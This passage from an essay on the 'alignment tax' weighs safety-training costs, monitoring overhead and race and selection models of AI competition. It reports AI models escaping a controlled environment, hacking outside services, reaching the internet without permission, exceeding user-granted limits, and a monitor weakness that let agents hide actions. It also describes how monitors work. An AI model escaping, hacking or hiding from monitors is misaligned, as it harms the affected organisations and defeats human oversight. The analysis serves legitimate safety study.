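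Results for reasoning models have been worse. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, a skill they learn through further training on hard problems. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a safe response. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed line of thought precedes a refusal, and SafeChain, created by another team, in which a long chain of reasoning comes first. The accuracy figures below are averages over three mathematics and science benchmarks, and the harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

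| Model | Accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80 |

DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain improved safety about half as much and lowered accuracy by seven points. One of the three benchmarks, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so a ten-point drop there means three problems. But accuracy also fell by about four points on a set of 500 problems, where chance matters less.

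The table also shows a loss of safety when ability improved. Teaching the model to reason raised its harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4, although nobody intended this. A developer may therefore have to realign a model after each improvement in ability, and may lose some of the improvement each time.

The SafeChain paper reported that its data could even improve reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues contradicted this. The disagreement may depend partly on the model. When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on a reasoning model descended from DeepSeek's, its accuracy on a science benchmark fell by only one point. The SafeChain data also came from a DeepSeek model, and the team suspected that safety data does less damage when it resembles what a model would have written itself. However, the safety gain was also small, with the model's harmful score falling by less than ten points.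 On a third model, SafeChain lowered accuracy by eight points and slightly raised the harmful score.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several methods, including better safety data and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better balance, but length alone evidently doesn't explain the tax, since DirectRefusal had the shortest reasoning and did the most damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such remedies help but still leave a slight loss. The survey's definition states that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, which is too strong because the larger models that Bai and colleagues trained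 are counterexamples, at least on the tests used.

AI can also look for the remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering agreement with the user, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods, tested them, read one another's results and tried again. For all ten failures, their best methods improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

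The team tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, but only as pass or fail. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's, so a loss too small to show up clearly would pass. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the one with the best safety score, so these small losses didn't count against a method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure. Their work is good evidence against losses as large as DirectRefusal's, but it doesn't show that the tax is zero.

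Whether the tax is zero also depends on the comparison. *SAVeR²* (2026), which describes a training method intended to avoid the loss, compares a reasoning model with itself. If $J(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning score before safety training and $J(\theta)$ its score afterwards, the tax is

$$T = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

Suppose a model scores 60 both before and after safety training, so it has no tax by this definition. A competitor might use the same computing power for more reasoning training and reach 62, which would put the safe model two points behind the best unaligned alternative. All the capability results above compare a model with an earlier version of itself or with another existing model, so they may underestimate the tax that matters in a race.

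### Computation

Training a model to follow instructions took little computing power in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues measured it in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training it to imitate answers written by contractors took another 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. Together, these two steps used less than 2% as much computing power as the original training. That figure excludes the contractors' labour and earlier experiments. Developers have since begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach reasoning, so the percentage can't be applied to current models.

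Safety training for a finished reasoning model can take even less computing. Huang and colleagues needed about ten minutes on eight processors to train on DirectRefusal data and about fifteen for SafeChain. SafeChain did less harm to the model's abilities but took almost 50% more computing because of its long chains of reasoning. Both amounts are negligible compared with the computing needed to train a model in the first place.

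Finding a good method takes more time and money than applying it. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments had about half an hour on one processor for each attempt, so 150 attempts would add up to about 75 hours of processor time. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the maximum of 48 hours would cost about $960. The team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. These costs are for correcting one well-understood fault in a small model, but developers also have to worry about faults that nobody has described yet.

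Monitoring a model while it works takes much more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company expanded after its models broke into other organisations' computers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the figure varies widely between tasks.

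If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power each task needs, a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can do only $1/1.2$, or about 83%, as much work. Unlike safety training, which ends, monitoring has to continue for as long as the model runs. Yudkowsky guessed that Friendliness would need at most a tenth of the programming hours, but his guess didn't include computing power or the possibility that developers would have to keep watching the AI after building it.

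Automated monitoring, unlike human review, speeds up with the AI it monitors, so a detector that uses 20% extra computing can stay at 20% as the AI gets faster. People get involved only when the system reports a likely breach of an important boundary. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The burden therefore depends heavily on the rate of false alarms, which OpenAI did not give.

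The monitoring did not catch everything, either. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in 2026, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A more reliable system might need more than 20%.

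### Time

Before 2026 there was little direct evidence of how much time a leading developer could lose to alignment. That July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case.

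OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and monitoring. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, and later said that run had restarted on 28 August. Some small experimental runs were still waiting. The company said the whole effort had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for either.

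A second pause followed in September. A model in training reached an outside chatbot even though it should have had no internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways a model could reach the internet. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to it. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

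The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. OpenAI fell behind by less than that overall because much of its work continued, but its largest run was delayed for longer because it stayed on hold after the two weeks in summer. The total also leaves out the slower pace that followed. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using a large stored collection of web pages. An OpenAI security engineer had explained in September that this is awkward because training draws on many different tools and resources, and thousands of researchers keep changing the environments in which the models learn.

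Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubts about going further and cutting data centres off entirely. He said research teams would practically have to move into the data centres, in Iowa or wherever they are. He also questioned whether the added safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. His second point resembles the first horn of the dilemma, because a delay disadvantages a developer only if its competitors don't accept a similar one.

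Anthropic had also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks that summer, and InfoCom reports that the company began restricting its newer models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy. The two companies had similar accidents and took similar precautions, so neither necessarily lost much ground to the other. A third developer that had no accident, or didn't notice one, could have gained on both.

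The pauses have ended, but OpenAI has added permanent steps. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these will eventually become safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and a review before each stage of development. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concedes that such requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but again doesn't say by how much.

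Automation might save some of this time. Chen and colleagues had another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, test more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score to 65% in an automated audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour. The released model, after full alignment training, scored 72%. But full alignment training may do much that the audit doesn't test.

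The same researchers expect harder problems to take longer. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test was short. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and testing a fix would also take days. Capability research gets faster feedback, so alignment could fall steadily further behind even if AIs did most of the work on both.

### When poor alignment is the greater cost

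It is debatable whether the time lost in 2026 was a cost of alignment, because most of the delay and extra spending came from containing AIs that nobody could trust. OpenAI paused because its models had gone where they shouldn't have. If they had reliably kept to their tasks, the company would have had much less reason to stop training, rebuild its research systems or spend an extra 20% on monitoring them.

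GPT-6.1 Astra shows how large such a cost can be, because OpenAI paid to develop a capable model and then couldn't sell it. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what its users had permitted. In mid-November OpenAI was still citing it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

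Poor alignment can also stop a model from helping its own developer. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that it did release, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. A model that fails can't assist the company's researchers, so it contributes nothing to the design of its successor. As long as people decide which AIs may work on new AIs, an AI has to be trustworthy to take part in self-improvement. This is nearly the reverse of step 3, because the AI that people can't direct falls behind.

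Developers also treat alignment as something customers want. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces the model as both the most intelligent and the most aligned in the world. This is advertising, so it is poor evidence about the model, but it suggests that OpenAI thinks alignment will sell. OpenAI already had reason to think so from InstructGPT, which made things up about 21% of the time on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A business that summarises documents would pay for that difference even if it didn't care about alignment.

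However, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was OpenAI's choice, and another company might have sold it. Customers can't always tell whether an agent will exceed its authority, and some might accept that risk to get a more capable one. The case is evidence that poor alignment sets back a developer that tests for it, fears the consequences and is willing to wait. It is weaker evidence that releasing the model would have hurt OpenAI commercially.

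### Competition without human buyers

People trained all of these systems, judged them and decided whether to use them. Models got higher ratings for obeying their users. Land's argument is about AIs that improve themselves and compete for what they need, without having to please anyone. Some of the evidence is of little relevance to that situation.

The evidence most favourable to Friendly AI is also the evidence that depends most on human buyers. The clearest example is that contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. That preference matters a great deal in a market where people choose between models, but it wouldn't matter if two AIs were competing to design better processors. Losses of reasoning ability, such as those Huang and colleagues measured, would still matter in that competition, since an AI needs to reason whether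 or not it has customers.

An unconstrained AI might still benefit from some kinds of alignment. If it ran thousands of copies of itself or built specialised assistants, it would need them to follow instructions and keep to their tasks. If one of them seized computers that another was using, the whole project would suffer. The AI would have to train and monitor its assistants much as OpenAI does, with itself in place of the human user, and would incur some alignment tax of its own. It would avoid the part of the tax that comes from serving people.

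None of these experiments isolates that part. They mostly train models to refuse harmful requests, follow instructions or avoid specific faults, and the most burdensome measures of 2026 were isolation and monitoring. In the terms used earlier, these are rules and human control. They don't test a final goal of human flourishing, which is the constraint that should slow an AI least. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may not have that goal. An AI that did have it might lose much less ability than models lost with DirectRefusal, or might need years of work before anyone trusted it.

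They also don't measure how fast an AI improves itself. A seven-point loss on a set of mathematics problems could slow a self-improving AI a great deal if it made every later step harder, or hardly at all if the AI could recover the points in its next round of training. A more relevant experiment would give two copies of one model equal computing power. One copy would have a final goal concerning people, and the other would aim only to become more intelligent. Each would then improve itself for many rounds without human approval. Researchers could try this on a small scale with weak models, but at the scale Land had in mind, the experiment would create the danger that Friendly AI is supposed to prevent.

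## When a small disadvantage decides a competition

Step 4 of the argument is that an AI that improves itself faster displaces one that improves more slowly. If this holds however small the difference, even a tiny alignment tax makes the constrained AI lose, and engineers gain little by reducing the tax. But the effect of a small disadvantage depends on whether it recurs, how long the competition lasts, and whether the leader can take what others already hold.

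### How handicaps accumulate

In a simple example, two AIs start with equal resources, meaning computers, energy or anything else they can use to get more resources. The unconstrained AI doubles its resources at regular intervals, and the constrained AI has some handicap. The figures that follow are illustrative arithmetic, not estimates from any source.

If the constrained AI always grows 1% more slowly than its rival, it has doubled 99 times when its rival has doubled 100 times. It then has half as much as its rival, or a third of the total. After its rival has doubled 1,000 times, the constrained AI is ten doublings behind and holds about 0.1% of the total.

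A single delay, by contrast, reduces the constrained AI's share only once. Suppose the constrained AI grows as fast as its rival but starts half a doubling period late because its makers were testing it. From then on it always has $2^{-1/2}$, or about 71%, of what its rival has, which is about 41% of the total.

Looking after people might instead require a fixed amount of resources, $H$, which the AI can't use for growth. If $R$ is its resources, $R_0$ what it started with and $g$ its growth rate, then

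$$\frac{dR}{dt} = g(R - H), \qquad R(t) = H + (R_0 - H)e^{gt}$$

When $H$ is 10% of the starting resources, the AI ends up with about 90% as much as its rival, or 47% of the total. The upkeep is a burden at first but soon becomes negligible relative to the AI's resources.

| Handicap | Share after 100 doublings | Share after 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate 1% lower | 33% | 0.1% |
| One delay of half a doubling | 41% | 41% |
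| Fixed upkeep of 10% of starting resources | 47% | 47% |

A fixed upkeep can still badly weaken the AI if it is large compared with its starting resources. At 90% of those resources, it leaves the AI with 9% of the total, and at 100% the AI never grows at all. The outcome also depends on what people want. Food, shelter and medicine are roughly a fixed upkeep, but if people insist on a tenth of everything the AI could reinvest, its growth rate is permanently 10% lower. Its share would then fall to 0.1% after only 100 doublings.

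Monitoring is also a continuing burden that grows in proportion to the AI's size. OpenAI's monitoring system in 2026 used roughly 20% extra computing power. If that slowed growth proportionately, a monitored AI would double five times while an unmonitored rival of the same initial size doubled six times. The monitored AI would then make up a third of their combined size.

Handicaps and advantages combine in one formula. Let $\delta$ be the fraction by which the constrained AI grows more slowly, $n$ the number of times its rival has doubled, $d$ any single delay and $h$ any head start, both measured in doublings. The constrained AI's share is

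$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{\,\delta n + d - h}}$$

A head start of three doublings means that the constrained AI begins with eight times as much as its rival. If it grows 1% more slowly, it keeps some of that lead until the rival has doubled 300 times, which is growth by a factor of about $10^{90}$. The observable universe contains only around $10^{80}$ atoms. Software can improve without using more matter, so atoms aren't a strict limit on intelligence, but it is hard to believe that any kind of growth could continue for so long.

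Growth has to stop eventually, and how it stops affects who loses. If each AI has its own limit, the slower one eventually catches up and the two are equal again. If they share a limited supply, their shares freeze when it runs out. A supply about a million times what they started with runs out after about 20 doublings, and an AI growing 1% more slowly still has about 46.5% of it.

The constrained AI can also lose share without being displaced. In the example with 1,000 doublings, it ends up with 0.1% of the total but has grown enormously, and it could look after people very well if its rival left it alone. The rival displaces it only by using its greater size to take what the constrained AI holds, or by claiming everything the constrained AI will need later.

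Land can object that steady doubling is the wrong model, because he described a loop in which each gain makes the next one come faster. Suppose an AI's growth rate is proportional to its resources. In suitable units,

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = R^2, \qquad R(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

so resources would become infinite at time 1. No real system could do that, but an AI might follow the curve for part of the way. An identical AI that starts 0.01 time units late has 91% as much as its rival when the rival has grown tenfold, 50% when it has grown a hundredfold, and 9% when it has grown a thousandfold. With this sort of growth, one brief delay can decide everything.

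The delay may have nothing to do with human values, though. A Friendly AI that grew 1% more slowly would still win this race if it started slightly more than 0.01 time units early. Accelerating growth magnifies small differences in funding, luck and timing just as much as it magnifies a small handicap from following human values.

Under steady growth, a slower improver loses nearly everything only if all of these conditions hold:

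- its handicap recurs in proportion to its size;
- the competition lasts for many doublings;
- it has no lead big enough to last until growth stops;
- it can't securely defend what it already has.

### A race for one prize

A competition can also end as soon as one developer builds an AI powerful enough to control what happens afterwards. Finishing a day behind the winner could then be as bad as finishing last. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race like this between teams that can gain time by neglecting safety.

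In their model, $n$ teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. When $\mu$ is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety.

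Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at $1 - e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if $e$ is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if $e$ is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all teams have chosen the same $s$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won one time in $n$ anyway, and those victories are now less safe, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

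$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about how safe its own victory would be.

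Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. For $\mu = 2$, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
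| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information increases the danger because teams can use it to decide when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When all teams know each other's capability, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead, but has to cut corners if the runner-up is close. In the model, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. But if capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

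Surprisingly, more teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With $\mu = 5$ and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In all three versions, the most capable team wins, just as it would if everyone took full precautions. Cutting corners only changes how dangerous the winning AI is. This threat differs from the one in step 4, where an unconstrained AI displaces a careful rival. Here, competition leads developers to drop constraints they would otherwise have kept.

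The scoring rule also gives the odds for a team that refuses to cut corners. With two teams and $\mu = 2$ again, a completely safe team wins about 45% of the time against a team that chooses a safety level of 0.9, and one race in eight against a team that takes no precautions. So even with a single prize, a small handicap decides the result only when the teams are otherwise almost equal.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model is simple and could be extended to include different levels of enmity between teams, uncertain knowledge of capabilities, or a race that develops over time. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model, one commenter suggested that developers might need some kinds of safety for their AI to work well in the real world. If so, the subtraction in $c - s$ is wrong for those kinds, and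 a team that skipped them would only hurt itself.

### Natural selection among AIs

Constraints might disappear even if no developer tries to remove them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AIs as it shapes animals and will favour selfish ones. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this.

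Hendrycks's argument uses three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three. Companies and armies will want different AIs for different jobs. Developers will reuse code, data and designs, so new AIs will resemble old ones even if nobody copies them exactly. Users will adopt some AIs more widely than others.

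Hendrycks gives the example of companies that tell their AIs to pursue profit within certain limits. Most say "never break the law", but a few say "don't get caught breaking the law". An AI with the weaker limit can do everything the law-abiding one can, and occasionally something profitable but illegal. Companies that use it will tend to do better, and competitors will copy them, so lawless AIs could become common even if no one wants them. He adds that evolution could be very fast, because many generations of AI might pass in minutes.

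An honest AI misses opportunities for as long as it operates, so its handicap recurs, as step 4 requires. However, Hendrycks's example leaves out the trust an AI can earn by following a strict rule, so the weaker rule is an advantage only where an AI gains more from breaking the law than from a good reputation.

Natural selection has often produced cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind it could protect people. Animals often help those who can return the favour, but he thinks humans will have little to offer far more capable AIs. Animals also help relatives. The usual rule is that such help spreads if $rb > c$, where $r$ is how closely the two are related, $b$ is the benefit to the relative and $c$ is the cost to the helper. People aren't related to AIs in this sense, so $r$ is close to zero, while two copies of the same AI are as closely related as possible. Groups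 of cooperators can also beat groups of selfish individuals, but a group of only AIs would do better than one that had to support humans. Hendrycks concludes that these mechanisms would make AIs kind to one another and possibly hostile to us.

The best-known criticism comes from the philosophers Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?* They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that these conditions are minimal and that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders choose which dogs have puppies, and often choose gentle and obedient ones, so fierce competition to reproduce doesn't make dogs more selfish. People can select for docility in AIs the same way, as long as they decide which AIs to copy.

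Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit traits from one or two parents and change in small, undirected steps. But AI developers copy good ideas from anyone, make large changes and can partly foresee the results. The more they do this, the less AI development resembles ordinary natural selection.

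One of Hendrycks's own examples shows why copying matters. He describes how Google's Chrome overtook Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which became known as slow and insecure. Microsoft then adopted the winning design for its own purposes, building a new browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, a Friendly AI would do the same with a competitor's winning strategy.

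Hendrycks also cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Designers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody can do that with the networks that replaced such programs, and today's language models develop abilities that their makers don't expect. The trend is real, but the newer systems could do far more than the old ones. It therefore shows only that developers will give up transparency for a huge gain, and is poor evidence that they would do so for a gain of 1%.

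Researchers made the argument again in April 2026, in a paper on "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of them work, they warn that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports their claim that an AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources people need to survive. They think this could happen long before AIs surpass people at every task.

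In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry writes that the PNAS paper argues against the more optimistic view he shares with Friederich, and that he sent the journal a reply. He also doubts the argument from convergent instrumental goals. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that argument depends on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are connected. If Boudry is right to doubt it, an AI would be more likely to acquire a drive to survive through selection than through intelligence alone.

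Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision. Land's unconstrained AI is feral by definition, so the comparison with dogs doesn't count against his prediction about who would win a contest with it. The comparison does suggest that it would be hard for such an AI to arise while people still choose which AIs to copy.

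Selection also wouldn't clearly favour Land's candidate, an AI devoted to intelligence. Like the ants, an AI might spread for reasons other than intelligence, such as being cheap, likeable or hard to remove. If Hendrycks is right, constrained AIs may lose, but the AIs that replace them could be no more devoted to intelligence.

### The race to settle space

The selection argument is most rigorous when applied to space, where nobody can supervise the competitors. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send out "seeds". Each seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, but the model also predicts which values would prevail among colonists.

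He assumed that nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. He also assumed that colonists have varied or changeable values, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that expansion continues long enough for selection to determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Let $x$ be the distance a seed travels, $T$ the time from one landing to the next, and $G$ the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver alive to the next stop. The colonists who stay at the frontier are those whose strategy achieves

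$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{such that} \quad G \ge 1$$

The colonists travel as fast as they can without dying out. On average, only one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives to found another colony. Colonists who stop to build something lasting fall behind, and their descendants don't take part in the next stage of the race.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns up the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists at the frontier have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit, so they leave a great deal behind. The fastest colonists hold the frontier in his model, but slower colonists with different values might come later, use what was left, and hold much of the space behind the frontier. Hanson named these later waves as perhaps the most serious omission from his model. He also left out differences in how hard it is to defend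 an oasis.

A small difference in speed also matters less over distance than it does in exponential growth. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a constrained AI's probes travel 1% more slowly than its rival's but leave a year earlier. They will arrive first anywhere the rival's probes can reach in under 99 years, which is a tiny part of the universe. But if Shulman was right that human-compatible goals would slow a probe by only one part in a trillion, a lead of about four days would be enough to stay ahead for 10 billion light-years.

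The number of generations matters too. *Space races*, a later study of how fast a species could settle the universe, observes that settlers in Hanson's model make short hops, so they pass through many generations and selection can greatly change them. Probes that crossed vast distances in one journey would have few generations, so selection would probably change them little.

Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they mostly compete. Hanson's prediction of a wildfire applies if our descendants coordinate no better than that.

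### Will values and competition decouple?

Hendrycks and Hanson both assume that an agent's values affect how well it competes. Many people who think about the long-term future expect this to stop being true. If every capable agent could copy its rivals' strategies, whatever its own values, competition would no longer favor some values over others, and the values AIs had at that time could last indefinitely.

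People who doubt this often point out that an AI that would accept any successor having power can skip most of the work of keeping its successors' values from drifting. It can also try riskier designs and copy itself more freely. Competition would then still favour values that require less checking.

The usual reply is that a superintelligence could check its successors with very few resources. Learning to pass on a goal might be difficult the first time, but the AI could then reuse the method. It might also need to design only a few successors before reaching a form it had no reason to replace. Doubters answer that the difficulty may grow with the AI. An AI could probably align a much simpler mind in minutes, but its successor would be more complex than itself and might work on new principles.

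The two sides disagree about whether checking delays an AI once or every time it designs a successor. By the earlier arithmetic, if an AI designs ten successors and each check delays it by a hundredth of a doubling, it ends up with 48% of the total against an otherwise equal rival that never checks. If it designs a thousand, it ends up with 0.1%. Nobody knows how many redesigns there would be or how long each check would take, so I don't think either side can be confident.

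Because unchecked successors may fight one another, selection should favour some intermediate amount of checking. It might favour less checking where unclaimed resources are plentiful, because an AI that expands quickly gets them first. Once all resources are claimed, the average AI can only replace itself, so expanding quickly helps less.

Human history offers only weak evidence that too much stability is a disadvantage. The most powerful societies today aren't the ones that control their members' beliefs most strictly. But people are born with desires that their government didn't choose, and they resist or leave when it frustrates those desires. An AI's designer might be able to choose all of its desires, so a stable AI might not have the weaknesses of a repressive state.

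An agent might also escape the pressure without outperforming anyone, if defending resources proves much easier than seizing them.

Even if competition never ends, it doesn't have to lead every AI to the same values. What succeeds depends on what the other competitors do, so a population can settle into many stable arrangements. Animals have competed for hundreds of millions of years and still have features inherited from very early ancestors. Concern for people could survive among AIs in a similar way, if enough of the early ones had it and rewarded it in one another.

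## Whether the competition can be stopped or limited

Even if human values slow an AI down and a faster rival would eventually overtake it, someone could stop the race before that happens. This reply to the first horn accepts that constrained AI is at a disadvantage and denies only that the competition has to continue. Bostrom had worked out a version of it by 2004, years before Land wrote about orthogonality.

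### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked whether evolution among future minds would preserve what makes life worth living, and described two ways it might not. In one, people copy their minds into computers and then replace their mental faculties, one at a time, with standard modules that work better. The resulting economy might be extremely productive but contain no conscious beings. In the other, minds stop playing. Bostrom suggested that people may enjoy music, humour and sport partly because these advertise one's qualities by using a lot of resources, like a peacock's tail. If minds could inspect one another directly, such advertising would be pointless, and those who only worked would grow faster than those who also played.

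A government could protect the players by taxing the workers. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the players grow 10% more slowly. A tax that takes 5% off the workers' growth and gives it to the players leaves both groups growing at 95% of the workers' original rate, so neither displaces the other. But the whole society grows 5% more slowly than a neighbour of the same size where everyone works untaxed. By the time the neighbour has doubled 100 times, the society that protected its players has about 3% of the two societies' combined wealth.

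Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could protect such values for good, because only a singleton has no rivals. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He argued that if uncontrolled evolution would end badly, only global coordination could prevent it, but he didn't claim to know that it would. The coordination would have to come while those who wanted it were still strong enough to impose it.

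A Friendly AI could be the singleton itself, in which case it would have to win the race only once, and its slower growth would no longer matter after that. It could also operate under a singleton that humans had set up to restrain its rivals. It would then never have to win, but the human institution would have to last.

### Alexander's gardener

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularised this argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) and used it to answer Land. He names competition that nobody controls after Moloch, a god to whom people in the ancient Near East were said to sacrifice children. In one of his examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food, and some of them make art. Once there are as many rats as the island can feed, a sect gives up art to spend more time foraging and leaves more descendants. After some generations no rat makes art, although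 no rat wanted that result.

Land uses the name Gnon, which reverses the initials of "Nature or Nature's God", for whatever determines which things survive, and he recommended complying with it. Another neoreactionary writer hoped to build a walled garden, a well-run society sheltered from outside pressure. Alexander expected both to fail, because complying with competition doesn't protect anyone from it, and a walled garden still has neighbours to compete with, like Bostrom's society with its tax. Alexander wanted a superintelligence with human values to take charge of everything and end the competition. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he called it "a Gardener over the entire universe" and described it as the only way to stop competition from grinding down all human values.

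Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that everyone is 100% selfish. Set the figure at 95%, it argues, and niceness can triumph. One of Alexander's own examples offers a way to test this. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1 a month. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. An owner who buys a filter gets back $1 and saves the other owners $999 between them. If the owner values a dollar in someone else's pocket at $w$ dollars of their own, the filter is worth buying when

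$$1 + 999w > 300$$

so $w$ has to be about 0.3. At 0.05 the filter is worth only about $51 to the owner, who won't buy it. If "95%" means instead that one owner in twenty is a saint, the lake gets 50 filters and stays almost as dirty as before.

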